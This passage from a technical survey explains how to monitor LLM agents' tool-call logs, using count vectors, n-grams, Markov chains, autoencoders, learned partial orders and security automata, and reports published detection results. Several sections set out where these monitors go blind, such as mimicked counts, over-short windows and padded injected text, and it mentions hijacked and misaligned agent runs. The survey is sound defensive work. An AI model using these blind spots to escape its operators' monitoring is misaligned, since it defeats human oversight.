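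Ignoring order can also prevent some false alarms. Sworna, Mousavi and Babar (2022), in *NLP Methods in Host-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe a program that reads two files at once. It may produce "open, read, write, open, read, write" on one run and "open, open, read, write, read, write" on the next. A detector that has stored only the first pattern may flag the second, though both are harmless and have the same counts.

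Liao and Vemuri compared weighted count vectors by cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = Σxᵢyᵢ / (|x| |y|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors have the same proportions. Their detector found the ten most similar normal processes and raised an alarm if the average similarity was below a threshold. It also raised an alarm for any system call that was missing from the training data. Cosine similarity detects a change in the mixture of actions but not in their amount. In the office example, a session with counts (30, 50, 10, 10, 0) has a similarity of 1 to one with (3, 5, 1, 1, 0), so a detector of this kind would raise no alarm for an agent that did ten times the usual work.

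The test data came from a simulated Air Force network that DARPA, a US military research agency, had used to evaluate intrusion detectors in 1998. Liao and Vemuri trained on 606 normal processes, which used 50 distinct system calls. They tested on 5,285 normal processes from another day and on 35 attacks. At a threshold of 0.72, the detector caught all 35 attacks and raised 23 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.44%. At a threshold that raised no false alarms, it caught only 10 attacks. Liao and Vemuri took these results from a curve plotted on the test data, so a threshold fixed beforehand might have done worse.

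In another test, Liao and Vemuri added a check against 19 known malicious processes and raised the threshold to 0.8. The detector caught 22 of 24 attacks. Both misses were cases of the same attack, which opened a new connection to the machine every four seconds until the machine could start no more processes. Each connection produced a process whose counts exactly matched those of a normal process. Counting connections to the whole machine would have exposed the attack, but the detector only counted within single processes.

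Kang, Fuller and Honavar (2005), in *Learning classifiers for misuse and anomaly detection*, gave the representation its usual name, "bag of system calls". They reported that standard machine learning on such bags often did better than detectors that looked for unfamiliar runs of consecutive calls. Intrusion detection researchers have since adopted the representation widely, according to *Ensemble of Random and Isolation Forests for Graph-Based Intrusion Detection in Containers* (2023).

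### Call frequencies in an embedded system

In *Learning Execution Contexts from System Call Distributions for Intrusion Detection*, Yoon, Mohan and colleagues (2015) applied counting to embedded systems, small computers that repeat a narrow task inside a larger device. Their simulated program resembled surveillance drone software. Once a second, it took a picture, compressed it, uploaded it on about half the runs, and sent a log entry to a server.

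They measured distance with a formula that extends the division by standard deviations:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The Mahalanobis distance scores a run by how far its counts are from the average counts μ. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each count varies and which counts rise and fall together. If opening a network connection normally comes with many reads and writes, a run with extra connections but no extra reads gets a high score, even if each count is within its usual range.

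A single average would have described this program badly because runs without an upload opened one network socket and runs with an upload opened three, so the average of about two matched neither. Yoon and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to sort 2,000 normal runs into five groups, which differed in whether the program uploaded the picture and in the picture's size. Their monitor measured the distance from a new run to the nearest group. They then ran each attack 300 times.

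| Attack | Share caught | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send stolen login details to an outside server | 100% | Extra network calls |
| Upload the picture to the attacker after a normal upload | 100% | Extra network and file calls |
| Upload the picture to the attacker when the program skips its own upload | 1% | Counts match a normal run with an upload |
| Erase the picture before compression | 100% | A black picture compresses to a small file, so fewer reads and writes follow |
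| Start a command shell | 100% | A system call that never occurs in normal runs |

The erasing attack made no system calls itself, but the monitor caught it through its effect on later steps. The monitor flagged 1.75% of 2,000 normal runs at one threshold and 0.85% at a looser one, with no loss of recall on these attacks.

Tracking order would not have helped catch the attack that the count-based monitor nearly always missed. Yoon and colleagues also tested a sequence model, which estimates the probability of each call from the calls just before it. It caught none of these runs because the attacker had reused the program's own upload routine and changed only the destination. On the attack that added a second upload after a normal one, the count-based monitor did better than the sequence model limited to short patterns. The sequence model caught no cases when its patterns covered up to three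 calls and all of them when they covered up to five.

Yoon and colleagues tested a handful of attacks on one simulated program, and they warn that the method may fail on software that doesn't behave regularly. An agent that both books flights and repairs code behaves much less regularly than their drone.

### Features that name no tool

Agents also gain and lose tools, which breaks a monitor that counts them by name. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, point out that if every tool in a session is new, a vector of known-tool counts is all zeros, whatever the agent did. They therefore also describe each trace by ten features that name no tool:

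- the number of calls, the number of distinct tools, and the second divided by the first, which measures variety
- the number of immediate repeats, where the agent calls the same tool twice in a row
- the number and share of calls to tools whose names contain a write-like word such as "send", "delete", "transfer" or "share"
- the largest and average number of arguments per call
- the largest and average length of the results

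Nine of these are order-invariant. The number of immediate repeats is not, since "read, read, send" contains one and "read, send, read" contains none. An operator who has only totals can instead count repeats anywhere in the session by subtracting the number of distinct tools from the number of calls.

Each feature has weaknesses. Variety falls as sessions get longer. An agent with five tools can score at most 0.5 over ten calls and at most 0.05 over a hundred, so the monitor should compare sessions of similar length. The write-like words are a rough guide to which tools change something. Abbasi and colleagues compared a list of fourteen such words with an AI assistant's labels of which tools make changes, and the words had a precision of 96% but a recall of only 44%. Better labels changed their detector's AUROC by at most 0.024, though an operator who wants to limit writes directly would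 need them. An attacker who plants text in a web page or document could pad or trim it so that the length of the result looks normal.

### What such monitors have caught and missed

*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best results. The team recorded 4,275 traces from a group of agents that answered questions about the stock market, and summarized each trace by 16 features, including token use, delays and number of steps. A classifier trained on normal and anomalous traces was right 98% of the time, and one trained only on normal traces was right 96% of the time. The numbers of tools, agents and steps were among the most influential features in both classifiers.

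But the labels made this task easier than it sounds. Pathak and colleagues labelled a trace anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the path an expert expected, or called any agent or tool more than once. Counting calls is enough to detect the last condition, which 1,484 of the 2,921 anomalous traces met. The better classifier missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the test set, and the other missed the same 13 and three more. Most of the missed anomalies were short traces in which the agents took a wrong path without looping or causing an error.

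Naagarajan and Streif studied failures that produce no error message, using customer-service tasks from τ-bench. In most of these failures, the agent gave up. Ranking 660 runs by their number of steps gave an AUROC of 0.72, because failing runs tended to be longer. When they asked an open-weight language model from Mistral whether each run had failed, it reached 0.43, no better than guessing. A detector that used the agent's internal activity reached 0.79. They recommend using such scores to decide which runs people should review first.

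Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, described a similar experiment in a talk at its DASH conference. It compared the statistical shape of each run's tool calls with a baseline of clean runs, across 656 runs of agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. This identified misbehaviour with 100% precision on well-defined tasks. The signal failed on vague tasks, and about 30% of the misaligned runs looked normal until someone compared their outputs. The statistics included the number, variety and order of the calls, so the result does not show how well counts alone would have done. Counts would probably also fail on vague tasks, because agents can reasonably carry out a vague request in many ways, which widens the baseline.

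A monitor that counts errors uses even less of the log. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested one that stops an agent at its second failed call, or if its answer contains a number that no tool returned. The monitor takes about 7 microseconds per trace, while the language model takes a median of 3.6 seconds. Gurram then replaced one argument in an agent's first call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The error counter fired on 3.2% of 374 corrupted runs and on 3.5% of clean runs of the same tasks. It did not distinguish the two because the corrupted calls executed normally. Among runs in which every call, including the corrupted one, executed without errors, 71% of answers were wrong, compared with 26% for the same tasks without corruption.

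Gurram also checked whether the monitor stopped the right runs. On 475 tasks with checkable answers, it stopped OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 186 times. Without the monitor, the model got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, fewer than the about 130 expected from a random choice of 186 tasks. Some of this gap comes from the model answering differently when it repeats a task. Even so, an operator who saw only that wrong answers fell after the monitor was installed could easily conclude that it stopped the right runs, when it had mainly reduced the number of answers.

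A monitor built from counts can also miss attacks. Zavrak argues that attacks on agents' tool traffic mainly change the content of the calls and leave structural metadata, such as counts, unchanged.

### Choices that change the result

The action vocabulary can be too coarse or too fine. If a coding agent does everything through one tool called run_shell, the count vector has a single entry, which is the number of times the agent called that tool. If the operator counts each shell command separately, the vector distinguishes listing a folder from deleting it. If the operator also splits by file name, nearly every session contains an action absent from the trusted sessions, so a rule that flags new actions flags nearly every session.

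Distinguishing more kinds of action also requires more data. A covariance matrix for D kinds of action contains D(D + 1)/2 distinct numbers, so five tools need 15 and 50 tools need 1,275. Naagarajan and Streif had only 64 trusted sessions in their main test, too few to estimate a matrix of that size reliably. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by merging all the calls whose counts never varied into one total, which should stay constant in normal runs. An agent's operator could instead group tools by effect, such as those that read, write, send, delete or spend.

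The window should match the time over which the harm builds up. *Intrusion Detection System for Applications using Linux Containers* (2016) describes a monitor that keeps counts of the last ten system calls and updates them with every new call. With such a short window, a monitor can react while an attack is under way, but an agent that reads ten files in each of 50 sessions would look normal in every window. A daily total for each user would show 500 reads. An operator can keep both counts, since each requires one addition per action.

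Mixing several tasks in one baseline can hide harm or reverse the signal. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, ranking airline runs by transcript length gave an AUROC of 0.74, because agents worked longer before giving up. In the retail tasks, the AUROC was 0.46, because failing runs were slightly shorter than successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif therefore fitted a separate length baseline for each domain. An operator who knows which task each session belongs to can do the same. Otherwise, clustering can recover the groups, as it did for Yoon and colleagues, but each additional group gives an attacker another normal pattern to imitate.

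### Harms that suit a counter

Counting works best when the harm comes from an agent doing too much of something. An agent stuck in a loop makes too many calls, most of which repeat earlier ones. The operator can distinguish a loop from a bulk download by counting the calls for each combination of tool and argument. Forty reads of the same file suggest a loop, while one read each of forty files suggests that the agent is collecting data.

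To detect bulk downloads, the monitor should also add up the rows or bytes that the tools return. One database query can copy a million customer records but add only one to the count of calls. The log therefore needs to record the size of each result, but not its content.

A monitor can detect runaway spending by comparing a running total of money or tokens with a limit, and it needs no learned baseline. The order of actions doesn't matter, because a total that never falls will exceed the limit at some point if and only if the final total does. A live monitor can therefore apply the same rule as an auditor and stop the agent before it spends more. It should include the price of each purchase in the total before allowing it, since a single large purchase can exceed the limit on its own.

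## Keeping order with n-grams and learned sequence models

Liao and Vemuri counted system calls as an alternative to an older method that keeps part of the order. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) introduced that method for programs that run with administrator rights. A whole run of such a program often produces a sequence of calls not recorded before, but the short sequences within it vary little. The team therefore recorded the short sequences a program makes in normal use and treated unfamiliar ones as possible signs of an attack. They ignored the calls' arguments and the time between calls.

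Most of their tests used sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent it 112 messages that covered as many normal variations as they could think of. These messages produced over 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls, the database of normal behaviour had only about 1,500 entries. When they compared other programs, including a web server and a file-transfer program, with this database, roughly 5% to 32% of the comparisons were mismatches.

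### The sliding window on a short trace

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, in *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, explain a later version of the method with a normal trace of seven calls, where mmap is a call that maps a file into memory:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap

A window of three calls starts at the left and moves one call at a time, so it covers five triples. One of them occurs twice, which leaves four to store:

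- open, read, mmap
- read, mmap, mmap
- mmap, mmap, open
- mmap, open, read

Suppose a new run has mmap instead of read as its sixth call. Its first three triples are in the database, but the last two, "mmap, open, mmap" and "open, mmap, mmap", are not, so the mismatch score is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

This percentage works badly for long runs, because a short attack hardly changes it. Hofmeyr and colleagues also measure each unfamiliar sequence's distance from the closest stored one, which is the number of positions where the two differ. Both unfamiliar triples here have a distance of 1. Another solution is to count mismatches in only the most recent windows, for example the last 20. Either score can trigger an alarm while the program is still running.

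The method can be applied to agents by replacing system calls with tool names. As with counts, the operator must first choose an action vocabulary.

### Sets, frequencies and look-ahead pairs

The detector just described stores only which n-grams occurred in training, so it treats one that occurred once the same as one that occurred a million times. It therefore misses any loop whose n-grams all occurred in training. If a coding agent's trusted sessions contain "edit, test, edit" and "test, edit, test", the agent can alternate between editing and testing indefinitely without causing a mismatch.

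Storing n-gram frequencies solves that problem. The operator makes a count vector with one entry for each n-gram instead of one for each tool, and can use the same rarity weights and distances as before. An ordinary count vector is the special case n = 1. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter point out in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* that a count vector is complete only when the program ends. For live monitoring, they instead tested a simple method that treats a sequence as suspicious if it was rare in training.

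The original 1996 detector stored neither whole n-grams nor frequencies. It used look-ahead pairs, which record that one call followed another at a certain distance. Suppose an office assistant's trusted sessions are these:

- read, note, search
- search, note, send
- read, search, send

The triple "read, note, send" never occurs in the training sessions, so a monitor that stores 3-grams flags it. A monitor that stores look-ahead pairs does not, because every pair in the triple occurs in one of those sessions. In one session "note" directly follows "read", in another "send" directly follows "note", and in the last "send" comes two places after "read".

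Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, measured how many more sequences a detector accepts when it stores look-ahead pairs instead of full sequences. Their training data for named, a program that looks up internet addresses, contained about 2,440 distinct sequences of ten calls. A detector using look-ahead pairs from the same data would accept 2.7 trillion. It would raise fewer false alarms, but attackers could more easily build a harmful sequence from familiar pairs.

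### What a window misses

Suppose that the assistant can also list the contents of a folder, and compare two more sessions:

- F: list, read payroll, list, send, list
- G: list, send, list, read payroll, list

F is the only log in which the agent sends an email after reading the payroll. The logs have the same count vector (three lists, one read and one email) and the same 2-grams.

| 2-gram | Times in F | Times in G |
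|---|---|---|
| list, read payroll | 1 | 1 |
| read payroll, list | 1 | 1 |
| list, send | 1 | 1 |
| send, list | 1 | 1 |

Any monitor that uses only 2-grams must therefore give F and G the same verdict. A monitor that uses 3-grams can tell them apart, because "read payroll, list, send" occurs only in F.

Longer windows also fail if the agent takes enough other actions between reading the payroll and sending the email. If there are m list actions before, between and after the read and the email, a window needs at least m + 2 actions to contain both. Any shorter window contains at most one of them and occurs equally often in both versions of the session. If the agent lists nine folders in each of these places, even 10-grams can't distinguish the two versions.

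The gap can be accidental, since an agent in a long session may easily do a dozen unrelated things between opening a file and sending a message. The one-bit security automaton described earlier would stop the email in F after any number of list actions.

In early work on intrusion detection, Hofmeyr and colleagues needed windows of at least six calls to detect every attack in their data, and nobody knew why. Tan and Maxion (2002) repeated the experiments in *Why 6?* and traced the number to a single attack on sendmail. The shortest sequence in that attack that never occurred in normal data was six calls long. Tan and Maxion call this a minimal foreign sequence, because all the shorter runs inside it did occur in normal data. A detector with a window shorter than the minimal foreign sequence finds nothing unusual, however much normal data it has.

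A window of six was therefore specific to one attack and one set of normal data, not a general rule. Tan and Maxion cite another team that found a window of two just as good. Tan and Maxion also tested a proposed shortcut: picking the length at which each call becomes nearly predictable from the calls before it. On the sendmail data, that happens at about six or seven calls. But they got a similar curve from completely random data, so the shortcut is not reliable.

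An operator who has an example of the harm can find its minimal foreign sequence by searching it for the shortest run of actions that is absent from the trusted sessions. The operator can't know the right window length in advance for an unknown attack.

### The price of a wider window

With v kinds of action, there are vⁿ possible n-grams. An agent with 20 tools has 400 possible 2-grams, 64 million 6-grams and about 10 trillion 10-grams. Real agents use only a tiny fraction of these, as sendmail did, but the training data must cover that fraction. Two hundred trusted sessions of 46 calls each contain at most 8,200 different 6-grams.

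Normal sequences that were missing from the training data cause false alarms. Inoue and Somayaji trained detectors on 21 days of calls from named and tested them on the next 12 days, which gave these rates:

| Window length | False alarms per day, n-grams | False alarms per day, look-ahead pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 9.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 34 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 1,534 | 7.1 |

Some of the increase comes from counting the same event several times. An unfamiliar run of six calls appears in one window of length 6 and in 27 windows of length 32. This can explain at most a 27-fold increase between those lengths, but the n-gram rate rose 169-fold. Most of the rest must come from normal sequences that are new only at length 32.

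Wider windows can also weaken detectors that use frequencies, because each n-gram becomes rarer. In *SCADS*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2021) found that AUROC on Linux system calls rose from 0.936 for single calls to 0.981 for runs of five, then fell to 0.957 for runs of ten.

To decide whether they had enough training data, Warrender and colleagues plotted the number of distinct sequences against the total number recorded, and stopped collecting when the curve became nearly flat. New sequences tend to arrive in bursts, so the team averaged the curve over several starting points. If an agent's curve is still climbing after all the trusted sessions, the operator can shorten the window or merge similar tools.

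### Markov chains

An n-gram set treats every unfamiliar sequence alike. A Markov chain instead estimates how likely each action is to come next, given the current one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits such chains to agent traces to predict how reliably an agent will finish its tasks. It groups similar steps into m states, adds two final states for success and failure, and estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

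qᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ + 1) / (cᵢ + m + 2)

Here cᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, and cᵢ is the total number of moves out of i. Adding 1 gives moves that never occurred in training a nonzero probability.

A monitor could use the same estimate. Suppose an assistant with five tools made 100 recorded moves from read_file, of which 30 led to write_note and none to delete_file. The estimated probability of a note is 31/107, or 29%, and that of a deletion is 1/107, or 0.9%. The monitor can score each move by −ln q, where q is the move's estimated probability, which gives 1.2 for the note and 4.7 for the deletion. It can then flag sessions with a high average score or a single very high score.

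This chain still can't separate F from G. The probability of a trace is the probability of its first action times the probabilities of its moves. F and G start with the same action and contain the same moves, so their probabilities are equal. A second-order chain, which uses the last two actions, separates them. It also needs more data to estimate, because five tools have 125 possible triples but only 25 possible pairs.

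*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests whether one step of memory is enough by comparing how well first-order and second-order chains fit the traces, with a penalty for the second-order chain's extra parameters. This is a sensible check before using a Markov chain, but it can't reveal a dependency that spans ten actions if the actions in between are uninformative. The paper tests its method on simulated traces from seven kinds of agent system and leaves well-known agent benchmarks, such as τ-bench, for later, so it remains an open question whether real agents fit a first-order chain.

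### Models with a longer memory

A hidden Markov model can store a fact for longer, because its states don't have to be actions. It could have one state for "payroll not read" and another for "payroll read", with outside email very unlikely in the second. Such a model would resemble a security automaton with probabilities instead of fixed rules. But training takes a lot of computation and may not find these two states. Warrender and colleagues compared hidden Markov models with simpler methods on system calls from several programs and concluded that the simpler methods are probably good enough for that problem.

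A recurrent neural network updates a list of numbers after every action:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The new memory hₜ depends on the old memory hₜ₋₁ and the latest action xₜ. To apply the payroll rule, the memory needs only one number, which changes from 0 to 1 when the agent reads the file and then stays at 1. But a network trained to predict the next action in trusted sessions will learn to store the payroll read only if that improves its predictions. If agents in those sessions emailed just as often after reading the payroll as before, storing it would not help.

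Wunderlich, Ring and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of System Call Representations for Intrusion Detection*, trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that can preserve information over long sequences, on labelled normal and attacked processes from a Linux server. They cut the processes into windows of 20 calls so that the network could raise an alarm before an attack ended, but this meant it could not use information from earlier windows. The best version flagged 95% of the windows from attacked processes and 16% of those from normal ones. Every window from an attacked process counted as an attack, even if the attack had not yet begun, so these figures only roughly measure how well the network recognized harmful behaviour.

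The same experiment shows that keeping order does not make up for grouping actions too coarsely. When Wunderlich and colleagues replaced the 341 system calls with the seven parts of the operating system that handle them, recall fell from 95% to 80% and the false-positive rate rose from 16% to 24%.

### An autoencoder for agent traces

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then approximately reconstructs the input from that list. If it is trained only on normal traces, it should reconstruct normal traces well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score.

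*Trajectory Guard*, which appeared in January 2026, applies this idea to agents. A language model first turns the task and each step of the trace into embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that represent meaning. A recurrent network then processes the steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers, and another recurrent network tries to rebuild the steps. A separate network compresses the task into 128 numbers as well. Training minimizes

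L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

The reconstruction term is the rebuilding error. The contrastive term is small when a task's vector is close to the vector of its own trace and far from those of other tasks' traces. The model can therefore respond to both a badly formed sequence and a well-formed sequence that belongs to a different task. On the validation data, it reached an F1 score of 0.92 with both terms, 0.82 with only the contrastive term, and 0.75 with only the reconstruction term. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and it is high only if both are high.

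The training set contained 5,752 normal traces from two public collections, one of customer-service plans in plain English and one of structured tool calls. For the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5 inserted one to three faulty steps into traces left out of the training set. The trained model's F1 score was 0.88 on the plans and 0.94 on the tool calls.

| Detector | F1 on both collections | Time per trace |
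|---|---|---|
| *Trajectory Guard* | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| Averaged embeddings, variational autoencoder | 0.69 | not reported |
| Averaged embeddings, isolation forest | 0.53 | under 1 ms |

The model took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 161 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, which is still fast enough to check an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The language models in the comparison are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

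These F1 scores come from a test set of 836 faulty and 1,000 normal traces. On that set, a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91 imply about 49 false alarms, a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. If only 1% of an operator's sessions were faulty, rather than almost half, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 16%, or about five false alarms for every correct one. The model also flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked traces from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 logs of failures in groups of agents. Neither set included normal traces, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

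Averaging the embeddings discards the order of the steps, but the test doesn't establish that this caused their low scores. The faulty traces contained extra steps, so they differed from normal ones in content and often in length, and *Trajectory Guard* also used the task, which the averages left out. Zavrak had much better results with order-invariant embeddings on RAS-Eval. Classifiers made of decision trees, trained on labelled attacks and pooled embeddings, reached an AUROC of 0.975, while graph networks that included the links between successive calls reached 0.917. Some of that success may come from the data, because the normal sessions came from eight language models and the attacks all targeted one. Still, pooled embeddings can evidently keep enough information to detect attacks. Labelled attacks probably help a great deal, since they allow a classifier to find the few numbers in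 the embedding that distinguish attacks from normal sessions.

Long traces are also a problem for the recurrent design. The F1 score of *Trajectory Guard* fell from 0.96 on traces of two to five steps to 0.87 on traces of more than ten, which the paper attributes to compressing every trace into 128 numbers. The agent sessions described earlier were several times longer. A later section compares a recurrent detector with simpler ones on hijacked agents.

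### When a different order is harmless

The opposite danger is that a monitor that has learned only the original order may flag a harmless change. One of the faulty traces in that test set contains such a change. The original plan was to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and transfer a landline. GPT-5 added two irrelevant steps at the end, but it also upgraded the phone before adding international calling. That swap is harmless because neither step depends on the other.

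Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, give an example from cloud computing. An agent has to set up a server in five steps:

- CreateVPC creates a private network and must come first.
- CreateVSwitch adds a section to the network.
- CreateSG creates a security group, which is a set of firewall rules.
- AuthorizeSG opens the group to certain traffic, so it must come after CreateSG.
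- RunInstances starts the server and needs both the network section and the authorized group.

Five steps can be ordered in 120 ways. Three of those orders satisfy these requirements, because CreateVSwitch can come before, between or after the two security steps. A strict sequence model that has seen only one of the three will flag the other two as anomalies. With more independent steps, the number of valid orders grows so fast that no training set could contain them all.

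A partial order describes such a task better. It specifies which action must come first in some pairs and lets the other pairs occur in either order. A monitor that uses it raises an alarm only if a trace violates one of the required orderings.

The theory of Mazurkiewicz traces, from computer science, offers a related way to decide when two sequences are equivalent. *Resourceful Traces for Commuting Processes* (2025) defines these traces using a dependency relation, which lists the pairs of actions that can interfere with each other, for instance by writing to the same place in memory. Two neighbouring actions may swap places if their pair is not on the list, and two sequences are equivalent if such swaps can turn one into the other.

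Under the payroll rule, reading the payroll and sending email depend on each other, while listing a folder is independent of both. Swaps can therefore turn session F into "read payroll, send, list, list, list" and session G into "send, read payroll, list, list, list". The read and the send are now adjacent, so even 2-grams distinguish the sessions. A monitor can get the same result by deleting every action except the two dependent ones, which leaves "read payroll, send" for F and "send, read payroll" for G, however many folders the agent listed in between.

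Ignoring harmless order reduces false alarms and lets a short window cover related actions that are far apart in the log. The operator's list of dependent pairs determines how much of the order the monitor keeps. If no two different actions depend on each other, any rearrangement is allowed, so the monitor keeps only the action counts. It keeps the full order if every pair is dependent.

The list should take arguments into account. Two writes to different files can happen in either order, but the order usually matters when both writes go to the same file, because the later version replaces the earlier one.

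### Learning a partial order from agent traces

The simplest way to learn a partial order is to check each pair of actions across successful traces. If both orders occur, neither action needs the other. If one action always comes first, that order may be required or a coincidence. When two independent actions occur in random order, there is a 1 in 16 chance that five traces will all show the same order. Ten actions form 45 pairs, so several false requirements are likely. In practice the problem is worse, because a language model may repeat the same order every time even when it isn't required, and more traces from that model won't help.

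Li and colleagues built a statistical method called BPOP for this problem. It assumes that an agent usually picks its next action from those whose requirements are complete, a set they call the frontier. For a candidate partial order, the probability of an action a in the frontier is

p(a) = (1 − ε) · exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)) + ε / r

The sum covers all actions b in the frontier, and r is the number of actions that remain. Q(a) is the logarithm of one plus the number of remaining actions that depend on a, so the formula gives more weight to steps that unblock others. β sets how much Q(a) affects the weight. Actions outside the frontier get only the last term, where ε is a small allowance for errors in the log.

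In the server example, the frontier after CreateVPC contains CreateVSwitch, which one later step depends on, and CreateSG, which two depend on. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, their probabilities are about 40% and 60%, and starting the server at this point has a probability of 0.25%. If the candidate order had no requirements, each of the four remaining steps would have a probability of 25%. Correct requirements therefore make the recorded traces more probable, while wrong ones make some of them very improbable. BPOP samples many partial orders in proportion to how well they fit the traces, and by default it keeps a requirement that occurs in at least a third of the samples.

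Li and colleagues tested this on six cloud tasks, using simulated traces and traces from several language models, and compared the results with requirements written by cloud architects. When the traces showed every independent pair in both orders, BPOP recovered the requirements with an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for the best existing method. Across a wider set of runs, the average score rose from 0.41 when the traces showed 80% of the independent pairs in both orders to 0.87 when they showed 90%. An operator could get more varied traces by having different models do the same task.

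BPOP aims to make agents faster by replacing repeated planning with a fixed plan. An unnecessary requirement only slows the agent somewhat, so BPOP is designed to include too many rather than too few, but in a monitor the extra requirements would cause false alarms. Even with the most varied traces, the learned orders were consistent with only 85% of the successful traces, so a monitor that enforced them strictly would have flagged the other 15%. Some of these conflicts may come from noise that the team added to the simulated traces. An operator could enforce only the requirements with stronger evidence, but the monitor would then miss some real violations.

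When several agents work at once, an operator can record part of the order directly. Palumbo and colleagues, for example, place a tool call before its result and derive other links from the messages agents exchange. These links don't require varied traces.

A partial order learned from successful runs can also miss security violations, because the operator may forbid an order of actions that the task allows. An assistant can complete its work whether it emails a customer before or after it opens the payroll. If the trusted sessions contain both orders, the learned partial order will correctly leave the two actions unordered, and a monitor that relies on it will let session B through. The operator has to add the payroll rule by hand.

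## Writing rules and automata for permitted sequences

To add the payroll rule by hand, an operator must first specify which log entries count as reading restricted data and which count as sending an external message. The rule then needs only a small state machine, one of the security automata introduced earlier. A program can also use harmless traces to build an automaton that permits only what those traces contain.

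### A state machine for one rule

The rule is "no external message after reading restricted data". Before applying it, the monitor sorts each tool call into one of three kinds:

- A restricted read is a read_file call for a file on the operator's list, such as payroll.csv.
- An external message is a send_email call with at least one recipient outside the company.
- Any other call, such as reading a public file or emailing a colleague, is "other".

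The machine starts in a state called Clean and moves to Exposed at the first restricted read.

| Current state | Restricted read | External message | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, go to Exposed | Allow, stay in Clean | Allow, stay in Clean |
| Exposed | Allow, stay in Exposed | Block, stay in Exposed | Allow, stay in Exposed |

Sessions A and B pass through it as follows.

| Action | Session A | State after | Session B | State after |
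|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | External message, allowed | Clean | Restricted read, allowed | Exposed |
| 2 | Restricted read, allowed | Exposed | External message, blocked | Exposed |
| 3 | Other, allowed | Exposed | Other, allowed | Exposed |

The agent in session B can still write its note, because the machine blocks only the email. An auditor can run the same machine over a finished log and raise an alarm wherever the table has "Block".

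Small choices in the program can change the verdict. Suppose an agent emails a client, reads the payroll and emails the client again. The machine blocks the second email, but a program that only checks whether the first read came before the first email would allow it.

Agents can also request several tools in one output. If an agent requests both the payroll file and an email in the same output, the model wrote the email before it received the file. The monitor should therefore check both calls against the automaton's state when the model produced that output.

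The machine should return to Clean only when the agent no longer has access to the data. Starting a new session is enough if the agent forgets everything between sessions, but not if it saved the salaries in a memory that later sessions can read.

An operator with several rules can run one machine for each and block a call if any machine blocks it. Twenty machines with two states each need 20 bits of memory. Merging them into one machine could require 2²⁰ states, which is more than a million.

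### Approvals and deadlines

Some rules require the machine to wait for an event. *MI9* (2025), which presents a system for controlling agents while they run, gives the example of a bank transfer. A transfer request moves the machine from "idle" to "pending approval", and the machine reaches its accepting state only if a manager approves within 60 seconds.

The deadline lets a live monitor enforce this rule, because the violation occurs when the 60 seconds run out.

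If an agent requests two transfers at once, a single machine could mistake the approval of a small transfer for approval of a large one. The operator needs a separate machine for each transfer, or a rule language that can refer to individual transfers. Kekatos and colleagues use metric first-order temporal logic, in which a violation could look like this:

transfer(x) ∧ ¬ONCE[0, 60 s] approved(x)

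The formula matches any transfer x that had no approval in the 60 seconds before it. The program MonPoly checks logs against such formulas, so the operator doesn't have to program the state machines. *VIGIL* (2026) presents another language, whose rules look like ordinary access permissions but can refer to the whole run. Its monitor turns each decision into a query for an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.

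### Compiling harmless traces into an automaton

A ban lets everything through except what the operator listed. Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, takes the opposite approach with Praetor, a firewall that blocks any tool call that doesn't fit the agent's past harmless behaviour. A program called the profiler builds the automaton in four steps:

1. It turns each call in the harmless traces into a state, made up of the tool's name and the names of up to three calls before it. An email sent after "read ticket, write summary" is therefore a different state from one sent directly after "read ticket".
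2. It records a transition whenever one state follows another, together with the arguments of the call.
3. It removes states with fewer than three recorded moves to another state, because such rare states give unreliable limits. It repeats this until none are left.
4. It calculates limits on the arguments for each remaining transition.

Taken literally, the third step would also remove the last state of every workflow, because that state has no moves out of it. A profiler of this kind should exempt final states.

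The limits depend on the type of argument. A number must fall within the range seen in the harmless traces, widened by 5% at each end. If refunds ranged from 10 to 200 dollars, the firewall would allow refunds from 9.50 to 210 dollars. An argument with a fixed set of options must match a value seen in those traces. For free text, the profiler computes embeddings of the harmless examples and averages them. The firewall allows new text only if its embedding is at most slightly further from this average than that of the most distant harmless example.

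While the agent runs, the firewall tracks the current state. For each requested call, it checks whether that state has a transition for the tool and whether the arguments are allowed. If so, it forwards the call and moves to the next state. Otherwise it blocks the call, logs it and stays in the same state, so the agent can try something else.

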